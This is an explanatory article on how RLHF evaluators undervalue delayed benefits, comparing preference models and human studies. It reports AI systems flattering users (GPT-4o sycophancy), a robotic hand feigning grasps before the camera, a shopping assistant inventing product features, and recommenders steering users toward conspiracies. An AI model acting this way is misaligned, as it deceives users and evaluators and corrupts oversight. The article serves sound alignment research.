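# Human feedback on actions that pay off later, and the short-sightedness it can train into AI models

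## What short-sighted feedback means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. An evaluator, either a person or another model standing in for one, compares or scores the outputs, and training makes the kind of output that evaluators rate highly more common. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether an answer is clear or a piece of advice is helpful. The method became widely known with ChatGPT.

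Evaluators usually judge an output soon after reading it, before they can see many of its consequences, such as whether a program is easy to maintain, a purchase works, or a student passes the exam without help. This matters most for delayed-payoff actions, which have drawbacks or little benefit at first and bring their main benefit later. An evaluator who gives that later benefit too little weight will rate such an action below a worse one that helps immediately. AI researchers call this sort of problem myopia, or short-sightedness, but they use the word for several different things.

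### From a comparison to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three stages: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy.

Developers typically have a language model write two responses to the same prompt and ask an evaluator which is better. People cannot judge every response a model writes during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the evaluators' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and it is trained to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The trained model's rule for choosing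 what to do is called its policy. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and with enough training a policy will find responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT and 31,000 for the final stage. The recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 system, became standard. Current recipes have many more stages, and RLHF is now used alongside training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems.

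Human opinion enters this process at the first stage, and everything afterwards builds on it. Evaluators judge a response after it is complete but before its later consequences have occurred. Someone comparing two bug fixes can read both in full, but nobody has yet run either one for a month or tried to build a new feature on top of it. The evaluator has to predict any benefit that would only appear in that month. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as relying mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about the field as a whole, saying that developers treat what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

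At least one developer, OpenAI, has blamed a failed release on short-sighted feedback. Its April 2025 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains why it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flattering and too ready to agree. OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it wrote that in this update "we focused too much on short-term feedback". The statement gives OpenAI's explanation but no figures showing how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

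### Reward, value and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, reward is the number a learner receives for an action. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. If the room is at 65°F, turning on the heater brings no reward right away, since the room is still too cold, but it is the right action because it leads to reward later.

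The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on. A room at 67°F and rising has a higher value than a room at 65°F and falling, although the current reward is 0 in both.

The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts in that total. The learner multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k. If γ is 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes, while if γ is 0, only the present step's reward counts. With γ at 0, turning on the heater would not raise a thermostat's total if the room were too cold to reach 68°F within one step.

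Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits software on its own, has to fix a bug in a badly organized program. Patching the bug where it appears has a value of 3 now and 0 later. Restructuring the code first has a value of −1 now, because it takes longer and gives someone more changes to review, and a value of 6 later, because every subsequent change is easier.

| Action | Now | Later | True total | Judged total |
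|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Restructure | −1 | 6 | 5 | −1 + 6w |

The last column shows the scores from an evaluator who counts only a share w of the later benefit. Restructuring is better by 2 overall, but this evaluator will prefer it only if −1 + 6w is greater than 3, so w must exceed 2/3. An evaluator who counts half of the later benefit scores restructuring at 2 and the patch at 3, and therefore picks the patch.

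The share w resembles a discount factor. If the benefit of 6 arrived exactly one step later, a learner with accurate rewards would also need a discount factor above 2/3 to favor restructuring. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner would restructure if the benefit came three steps later (a discounted total of about 3.4) and patch if it came four steps later (about 2.9). But the developer chooses the discount factor and can raise it, whereas w depends on the evaluator's judgment and alters the score before the learning algorithm receives it. Raising the discount factor therefore doesn't restore a benefit that the evaluator left out.

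### Three things called myopia

So the short-sightedness may lie in the evaluator, the training objective or the trained policy. These often occur together, and people often conflate them, but each can also occur alone.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on video and social media sites, are a good example of short-sighted evaluation under a far-sighted objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that recommender systems using reinforcement learning maximize total clicks or other engagement over time. Each click reflects only what the person wants at that moment. In their toy example, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system's first attempt to draw him in earns −100. Once he has become a believer, each further attempt earns +100. A system that plans over three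 or more steps accepts the initial loss and converts him. Its objective and policy are both far-sighted, but Bob, whose clicks evaluate it, never considers the future. According to Denton and colleagues, something similar happened on real platforms, which moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing "long-term value" but mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back, which can make problems such as addiction worse.

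Conversely, a short-sighted objective can be paired with a far-sighted evaluator, and the resulting policy need not be short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimization as training in which only the reward for the next action counts, equivalent to a discount factor of 0. In its method, an overseer includes in that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Suppose the evaluator in the coding example foresees the future accurately, so that w is 1. Restructuring then immediately gets a score of 5, and patching gets 3. Training that counts only the present step will still favor restructuring, because the present score already includes the later benefit.

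A policy can also prefer quick benefits even when neither the feedback nor the objective favors them. If the coding agent never happens to try restructuring during training, it keeps patching, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. This is true even if the evaluator would have given restructuring full credit and the objective would have counted every later reward.

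The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that training a model on the present step alone does not guarantee that it will think only about the present step. Suppose a button gives an agent +1 in the current episode of training and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor thought the same way, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too. It then gives up 1 but avoids losing 10. This is a rather exotic thought experiment, but it shows that a short-sighted objective does not rule out a policy that sometimes gives up reward now for reward later.

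Lambert notes that ordinary RLHF for chatbots usually treats an entire response as one action and the episode as over when the response ends. Implementations typically set the discount factor to 1, which makes every word of the response count equally toward one score but doesn't make the training far-sighted, since there is no later step whose reward could count. Carroll and colleagues list this kind of training among the setups that resemble a fully myopic objective, but warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. Developers can also model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode. In the usual setup, though, a benefit that comes after the response can influence training only through the evaluator's guess about it. The evaluator's short-sightedness therefore matters a great deal, because the rest of the process can't correct it.

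### How a judgment misses a later benefit

Sometimes the evaluator lacks information needed for a good forecast. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose evaluators watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which feedback from a partial view leads a policy to make its performance look better than it is, or to go to excessive lengths to justify itself and make an impression. Both works concern facts about the present that the evaluator does not see, but missing such facts can also make a future benefit hard to predict. An evaluator who sees only the lines that the coding agent changed, and not the dozen other files that depend on them, has little basis for expecting a benefit of 6.

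An evaluator may have every relevant fact and still fail to foresee the result. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help, even though the whole board was visible. Evaluators also miss problems in more ordinary work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, and they add that companies often pay per example, which gives evaluators a reason to hurry. If people overlook so many mistakes that are already in front of them, there is little reason to expect them to predict well what a change to a program will be worth in six months.

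Other evaluators foresee the benefit but give it too little weight. A student may know that working through a problem would teach more than copying the solution, and still give the solution a thumbs-up. Denton and colleagues argue that preferences are often biased toward immediate satisfaction, and give the example of AI that finishes a task instantly and so displaces the effort that learning requires. They base their argument on a survey of other research and do not measure how much weight evaluators give to the future.

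An evaluator is right to give restructuring no credit if the company plans to delete the program next week. The 6 in the example is the expected benefit after allowing for such possibilities, and w measures how far the evaluator falls short of it. It is harder to say whether people who knowingly prefer a smaller benefit now are making an error. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that overruling them raises a problem of paternalism, and no formula for w resolves that problem.

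Finally, the model itself can mislead the evaluator. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on ratings given right after each conversation, with a larger language model playing the customer. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real usefulness of the advice fell. In one case, the assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. Liang and colleagues use the term "positive illusion" for this pattern of inventing or exaggerating good points and playing down bad ones.

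These failures can add up. Suppose restructuring is certain to bring its benefit, but an evaluator puts the chance at 80% and also gives future benefits three quarters of their proper weight. Neither mistake alone would change the choice, since 0.8 and 0.75 are both above 2/3. Together they reduce w to 0.6, and the evaluator chooses the patch.

The shopping assistant differs from the other cases because its customers expected too much. Inflated expectation means giving a promised future benefit too much credit, while undervaluation means giving a real one too little. Hidden facts and poor foresight can cause either error. A model that misleads its evaluator usually inflates expectations, because in training it gains by making its own work look good, but it could also cause undervaluation by talking the evaluator out of a worthwhile alternative.

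Short-sighted feedback can also overlook later harm. In another toy example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait is the best choice for a system that looks one step ahead but a bad one over a longer period, because it wins attention now and loses trust later. An evaluator who ignores the future will overrate it. That judgment is short-sighted, but it doesn't undervalue any future benefit. Much of the writing on myopia in AI, including most of what Denton and colleagues discuss, concerns harms of this kind, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that evaluators undervalue good actions whose benefits come late.

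Undervaluation and inflated expectation also need opposite corrections. Suppose restructuring a second program would bring only 2 later, for a true total of 1, but the agent persuades the evaluator to expect 6. The evaluator then scores restructuring at 5 and prefers it to a patch worth 3. Telling evaluators to give more credit to future benefits would improve their choices for the first program but make them easier to fool on the second.

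## What a choice between two clips says about the future

Before correcting evaluators in either direction, a developer has to know how much their judgments already account for the future. Much of the evidence comes from a kind of RLHF in which people watch two short clips of an agent, such as a robot or a vehicle in a game, and pick the one they prefer. A clip usually stops before the task ends, so the person might judge only what it shows or might also consider where the agent seems to be heading. The learning algorithm can't observe which the person did, so its designers have to assume one or the other, and a wrong assumption can give the agent the wrong goal.

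The algorithm's job is to recover a reward function, which plays the same part as a chatbot's reward model but gives a number to each step of behavior. The clips contain no rewards. They show only states, meaning the situation at each moment, and the actions that lead from one state to the next. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function, uses it to score both clips in a pair, and turns the difference into a probability:

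P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The algorithm then adjusts its guess to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

This still leaves open how to compute a clip's score from the rewards of its individual steps. The three main proposals differ in how they treat what happens after the clip ends.

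### Three ways to score a clip

Take a clip of n steps that starts in state s₀, ends in state sₙ and brings rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. The simplest score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards inside the clip:

Partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularized this assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and most later work adopted it. It implies that people ignore everything after the clip ends. In the earlier coding example, a clip of the agent restructuring the program has a partial return of −1 if it stops before the benefit arrives, and a clip of the patch has a partial return of 3. An evaluator who judged by partial return would have w = 0.

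Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge decisions instead. Their measure is regret:

Regret = V\*(s₀) − [r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V\*(sₙ)]

V\*(s) is the value of state s for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. The first term is the highest total reward available when the clip begins. The bracket is the highest total available when it ends, including the reward already earned during the clip. Regret is the difference between them, which is how much reward the agent's decisions lost. It is 0 if every decision in the clip was perfect and positive otherwise, and people should tend to pick the clip with less regret.

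If an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The steps toward the goal have a regret of 0, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has taken two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Games such as chess, where the only reward comes at the end, are a more extreme case because every clip from the middle of a game has the same partial return.

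The formula above assumes that actions have predictable results. When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues instead add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip, where Q\*(s, a) is the total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards, so luck doesn't affect the score. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but its regret is still positive because the ticket was a bad bet.

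The third score, the bootstrapped return, comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*:

Bootstrapped return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ)

V has no asterisk here because it is the total the evaluator expects after the clip, which may be wrong. When two clips start in the same state, V\*(s₀) is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. If the environment is also deterministic and the evaluator's expectations are correct, regret and bootstrapped return favor the same clip.

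### The car and the treasure

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe but drives toward the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already likely to crash but ends up with only a scrape. The researchers give no numbers, so suppose the reward is −2 for a scrape, −20 for a crash, and 0 for safe driving.

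| Clip | Best total at start | Reward in clip | Best total after clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The second car starts at −2 because a scrape is the best outcome still available to it. If people judged by partial return, 88% would pick the car that is about to crash, whereas nearly everyone would pick the scrape under either of the other scores.

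Partial return leaves out a later harm in the car example and a later benefit in Marklund and Van Roy's. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each move lowers its return slightly. Path A takes the robot to the left edge, with a partial return of −1. Path B is a longer detour, with a partial return of −2. The better path depends on the map. B makes more progress if the left edge is a dead end, but A does if the grid wraps around so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

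Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and each further move subtracts 1. Someone who believes in the dead end might expect six more moves after A and three after B. Someone who believes the grid wraps around might expect only two more after A.

| Evaluator's belief | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| The grid wraps around | −1 + 8 = 7 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

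With the dead end, B is a small example of a delayed-payoff action. Partial return does not explain well why people choose it. An algorithm that assumes partial return can either treat their choices as noise or assign reward to the detour squares themselves, and an agent trained on that reward will seek out those squares.

### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1. After reading the rules and driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of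 clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs in which the clip with the higher partial return also had the higher regret.

They then measured how well each score predicted people's choices, using a loss that is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people picked. The typical probabilities in the table are converted from the published losses.

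| Model of the choices | Loss | Typical probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| All three parts of regret, freely weighted | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but no model predicted individual choices very well. The last row is the most informative. For this row, the researchers estimated from the data how much weight people gave to the value of the starting state, the reward inside the clip, and the value of the final state. With the weight on reward inside the clip set to 1, the final state got 0.94, so people counted what could still happen after a clip almost as heavily as what they saw in it. The starting state got about half the weight that regret requires, so people only partly allowed for an agent starting in a bad position.

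That 0.94 is the closest this research comes to measuring w, and it is well above the two thirds that an evaluator would need to favor restructuring in the coding example. But it comes from a selected group of 50 people, who made 1,812 choices. The researchers started with 143 participants and removed 58 for poor scores on a quiz about the game, then 35 more for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Two of the seven quiz questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering a brick area is ever a good choice, and the correct answer to both was yes. Someone who would never accept a loss now for a gain later could still pass, but only by doing very well on the other five. The quiz was a sensible test of understanding, but it probably also left a somewhat more far-sighted group.

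The assumed score also affected what the algorithm learned. With plenty of human choices, both methods produced a van that drove almost perfectly, but with fewer choices, the method that assumed regret did so more often. On the first batch of choices, the method that assumed partial return produced driving worse than random, so the researchers collected a second batch with pairs of clips chosen to fix the problem.

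Suppose that the algorithm adds 2 to the reward for every step. Every three-step clip then gains 6, so the difference between any two of them stays the same, and so do the predicted choices. But a move that had a reward of -1 now has a reward of 1, and the van does best by driving forever and never delivering. If people judge by partial return, comparisons of equally long clips can't rule this out. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret instead, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

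Choices based on partial return can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. An even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 is a good bet, but an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10 is a bad one. A person who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks a win first, not playing second and a loss last in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn from those choices whether to play.

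### When a forecast passes for a reward

If people include the future in their judgments but the algorithm assumes that they don't, their expectations end up in the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this had already happened in the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, where reward functions learned under the partial return assumption reflected rewards that people anticipated.

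Training can then count the same benefit twice. In a third program for the coding agent, restructuring is worth −1 now and 3 later, for a total of 2. The patch is worth 3 now and nothing later, so it is the better choice. An evaluator with perfect foresight scores restructuring at 2 and the patch at 3. But the algorithm records the 2 as the reward for the restructuring step alone, and it learns from other clips that the easier work afterwards brings 3. An agent that plans over both steps adds these to get 5, so it restructures. The agent gives the future too much weight even though the evaluator made no mistake.

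Regret avoids the double counting because it subtracts the value of the starting state. Restructuring lowers the best available total from 3 to 2, so it gets −1. The easier work afterwards gets 0, because by then the agent can already expect the 3. The patch also gets 0, so the agent correctly prefers it to restructuring.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show what happens in general when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm learns an approximation of each action's advantage and treats it as reward. The advantage is the negative of the regret, so it is 0 for the best action in a state and below 0 for every other. If the approximation were exact, the mistake would do no harm, because an agent could never do better than 0 at any step, and the best policies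 would stay the best at any discount factor. This helps explain why the standard method often works even though its assumption about people is poor.

A learned approximation has errors, though, and these matter most when an agent can return to a state it has already visited. If the learned advantages along some loop add up to more than 0, an agent that doesn't discount future reward can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, in which the agent takes whichever action has the highest learned advantage and does no further planning.

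When people judge by bootstrapped return, the mistake can be worse. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5. In the clips people see, the first action happens to lead to a state with a value of 1, and the second to a state with a value of −1. People score the clips at 1 and −0.5 and pick the first. If enough pairs look like this, the algorithm wrongly assigns the first action the higher reward, even if people's expectations are perfectly accurate.

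Ordinary chatbot training largely avoids these problems. Each episode ends with the response, so even if a rating includes a forecast, there is no later reward to count a second time. Knox and colleagues describe this as setting the discount factor to 0 between responses. That is hard to justify in a long conversation if the learned numbers are rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages. Double counting becomes a risk when developers use ratings that already include a forecast to train an agent over many steps.

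### Separating what people want from what they expect

The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that people know how the world works. Suppose the left edge of the treasure grid is a dead end, but the evaluator believes that the grid wraps around and so picks path A. An algorithm that has the correct map, and assumes that the evaluator has it too, can fit this choice only by inferring a large reward for going left. An agent trained on that reward will keep moving left and never reach the treasure.

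Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn a reward function r and the evaluator's expectations V together from the same choices. They prove what they call an alignment theorem, which depends on two assumptions.

- Some reward function captures what the person wants, in the sense that the person prefers whichever complete future has more total reward on average.
- The person has one fixed picture of how the agent will behave and how the world will respond after any clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that this picture attaches to it. The picture need not be accurate. It must, however, be one in which the effects of a clip eventually fade.

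Under these assumptions, at least one pair of r and V gives bootstrapped returns that reproduce all of the person's choices between clips. In any such pair, r alone ranks complete futures the way the person would. The algorithm can therefore keep r, discard V, and plan with a better model of the environment.

This works because r and V affect choices between clips differently. Two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a preference between them can only come from the rewards inside them. If the rewards are equal and the end states differ, the preference reveals V. In the treasure grid, the mistaken evaluator's choices would show a small penalty for every move and a high V at the left edge. The agent would keep the penalty and the goal of reaching the treasure, discard the evaluator's V, and take the detour. In chess, people like clips in which their side captures the queen only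 because they expect the capture to help it win, so the capture belongs in V and the win belongs in r.

Marklund and Van Roy checked this in a simulation with two artificial evaluators on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The algorithm recovered nearly the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people, although the simulation made the task harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Learning was considerably slower when the evaluators' expectations were large compared with the rewards, as they usually are for actions with delayed payoffs, and faster with pairs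 that ended in the same state. Apart from random noise, the simulated evaluators followed the bootstrapped return model exactly, which no real person would do.

Assuming that people judge by bootstrapped return is fairly safe. If they really judge by partial return, an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return will learn a V of 0 and still learn the right rewards. But an algorithm that assumes partial return can fail when people look ahead. No method in the comparison works reliably when people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs.

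The theorem also assumes that people compare clips of every kind, including some in which the reward arrives, and this assumption can fail when payoffs are delayed. If every clip of the coding agent ends when it submits its change, the later benefit of 6 never occurs inside a clip and is counted only in V. Keeping V therefore also keeps the evaluator's mistakes, while discarding it to remove them loses the 6 and leaves restructuring with a score of −1. Developers can avoid this tradeoff by showing the evaluator the outcome, whether by using longer clips, waiting for real results, or simulating them.

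### Changing what people judge

Developers can also keep the algorithm's assumption and try to make people's judgments fit it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this, using the delivery game.

First, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This requires knowing the true rewards, so it tests whether people can be influenced but is not a practical method. Second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose, with practice rounds and corrections. Third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

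The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with the target, meaning that people picked the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

| Intervention | Target | People (influenced / control) | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
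| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people either quantity, partial return or regret, had large effects. Training people in either one also worked as long as they stayed in the same game. The "new game" rows come from a follow-up in which people learned the method with the delivery van and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Only the training in partial return carried over to the spaceship.

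Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Regret is harder to calculate, and the people who learned it found it harder to concentrate, rating the difficulty at 2.4 out of 7 compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They agreed with the rule they had learned more than the other group did (6.6 compared with 4.8), so they weren't rejecting the idea itself. Training also had less room to improve the results, because the control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time without it.

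Rewording the question had a similarly lopsided effect. Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices noticeably more short-sighted, while asking about decision-making made no clear difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, neither of two reworded questions significantly increased agreement with its target. A carelessly worded instruction could plausibly make evaluators ignore the future, but this study gives little reason to expect that better wording would help them predict it.

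The groups are small, and the researchers again excluded many people who failed checks of understanding or attention (19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main question experiment). The control groups, which received no special instructions, are still useful as a repeat of the earlier study. Their choices matched regret more often than partial return in all four comparisons in the table.

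### From grid worlds to language models

People who understand a simple task seem to take the future into account without being told to. If evaluators undervalue delayed benefits, the more likely cause is therefore inaccuracy in V, what they expect to come next. It is unlikely to be simply that they ignore everything after a clip ends.

The grid experiments are weak evidence of how accurate V is in harder cases, because they made V unusually easy to get right. Participants knew what everything was worth, could see the whole map, and in most of the experiments faced no chance events. They could estimate what would follow a clip by counting squares. Someone reviewing a change to a large program has no comparable method. Marklund and Van Roy expect evaluators' beliefs to matter more as tasks become more complex and their delayed consequences harder to anticipate.

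The grids also leave out impatience. The van and its money were imaginary, and the participants neither suffered the early setbacks nor waited for the later benefits. A student who rates an AI tutor does both, so we can't infer from the weight of 0.94 how that student would weigh a frustrating lesson today against a better exam result next month.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns single responses, for which the different models of judgment are largely equivalent. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same state, and if training treats the end of the response as the end of the episode, regret and partial return predict the same choice. Researchers therefore can't tell from these ratings whether the rater was thinking about the future. To find out, they have to compare what raters expected with what later happened, or vary when the benefit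 arrives and see whether the ratings change.

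## How people judge actions whose benefits arrive late

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have made both kinds of comparison outside AI, and their studies help explain why people undervalue later benefits. As with evaluators of AI, people may care less about a benefit because it comes later (discounting), or may have to judge an action before they can observe its benefit. They may also neglect the benefit, meaning that they receive information about it but learn too little from it. Showing evaluators the later results should help those who couldn't observe them, but it may do much less for those who discount or neglect them.

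### When only the information is late

In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) designed a task in which discounting should play almost no part. Participants chose repeatedly between two colored rectangles or, in a second study, two patterned discs. There were six options in all, and each gave points in two parts, one shown right after the choice and the other a few seconds later, after the next choice. Both parts counted equally toward a payment at the end of the session, so nobody could get money sooner by favoring the first part.

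For example, one option might bring 5 points immediately and 9 later, while another brings 8 immediately and 4 later, with small random additions each time. The first is better by 2 points overall, but someone who gives the later points less than 60% of their proper weight will choose the second.

| | Colors | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 87 | 90 |
| Weight on immediate points, relative to delayed points | 2.4 | 1.4 |
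| Correct choices when the better option paid more immediately | 88% | 77% |
| Correct choices when the better option paid more later | 53% | 62% |

These weights correspond roughly to a w of 0.41 for colors and 0.72 for patterns. In the coding example, the color group would fall well short of the two thirds needed to favor restructuring, and the pattern group would barely exceed it. Haste is unlikely to have caused the difference, because the bias was larger with colors, where people had ten seconds to choose instead of three and the points stayed on the screen while they chose.

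Practice made the bias worse. Over 105 choices, immediate and delayed points both came to influence people more, but the influence of the immediate points grew about three times as fast with colors and nearly twice as fast with patterns. Cotet and colleagues acknowledge that their main model can't reproduce this continued growth. The model assumes that people move their estimate of an option a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result. This fraction is called the learning rate, and in the color task it averaged 0.27 for immediate points and 0.14 for delayed ones. Starting from zero, a person with these rates would reach 79% of the true immediate value and 53% of the true delayed value after five results, and 99% and 90% after fifteen, so under the model the gap should eventually close.

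The researchers also tracked participants' eyes with webcams to see whether people overlooked the delayed points. Of 75 people in the pattern task, 21 looked significantly longer at the immediate points and 14 looked significantly longer at the delayed ones. On average, people spent about 52% of their looking time on the immediate points, and those who looked at them more were, if anything, slightly less biased. In two further studies, looking more at the immediate points was weakly linked to greater bias. Attention may therefore contribute a little, but it can't account for most of the bias. Memory tests point more clearly to poor learning. In one of the further studies, people misjudged the immediate part of an option by 2.0 points on average and the delayed part by 2.7.

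Another 57 people first watched someone else make 63 choices and then made 42 of their own. They still gave the immediate points about 1.8 times as much weight. This version is closer to an evaluator's position, because an evaluator usually watches an agent act.

Cotet and colleagues consider it implausible that participants in the color task gave up money just to see good news a few seconds sooner, because they calculate that participants would have had to pay at least €1.09 for that pleasure. The experiment therefore isolates neglect better than the other studies here. Across four studies, however, a model with no bias was the best fit for a third of the participants.

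An evaluator's expectations about a new action presumably come from experience with similar ones. If the later effects of those earlier actions registered only weakly, even a patient evaluator who had seen every result could expect too little from the new one. The task delayed points by only seconds, whereas software can take months to become easier to maintain. The task also showed people which choice had produced each delayed result, which ordinary life rarely does. But someone reviewing software can keep notes and reason about causes, which participants had little time to do.

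### Students rating their teachers

Good teaching often pays off after the course has ended. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this at the US Air Force Academy, using the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses. All sections of a course share a syllabus and exams, and mathematics professors divide the grading by question, so a lenient professor can do little to raise one section's grades. Every student must also take later courses that build on introductory calculus, including engineering. These rules remove the usual worries that good students seek out good teachers, or that students with bad teachers avoid the subject afterwards.

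Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' grades in calculus and in the later courses those students took. They then ranked the professors on both measures and on students' ratings of how effectively each professor had helped them learn. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means that they are exact opposites.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
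|---|---|
| Student ratings and effect on calculus grades | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and effect on later grades | −0.31 |
| Effect on calculus grades and effect on later grades | −0.68 |

The professor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth in student ratings. Senior professors did worse than lecturers on calculus grades and better on later ones, by about 0.7 standard deviations in each case. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced teachers may keep closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones teach more broadly.

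Students could produce nearly the same pattern by ignoring the future, without punishing teachers for deeper learning, although Carrell and West use the word "punish". If students cared only about what raised their current grades, the correlation between ratings and later grades should be roughly 0.36 × −0.68, or −0.24, because professors who raised current grades tended to lower later ones. The actual figure of −0.31 is fairly close.

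The size of the conflict is also uncertain. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by only about 5% of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in later courses, and the negative relationship between these two effects was not significant in the underlying statistical model. In a 2008 version of the work, Carrell and West reported a milder result, that student ratings predicted later achievement poorly across all subjects. It is safer to conclude that ratings are a weak guide to later benefits, and that in calculus higher ratings may go with smaller benefits later.

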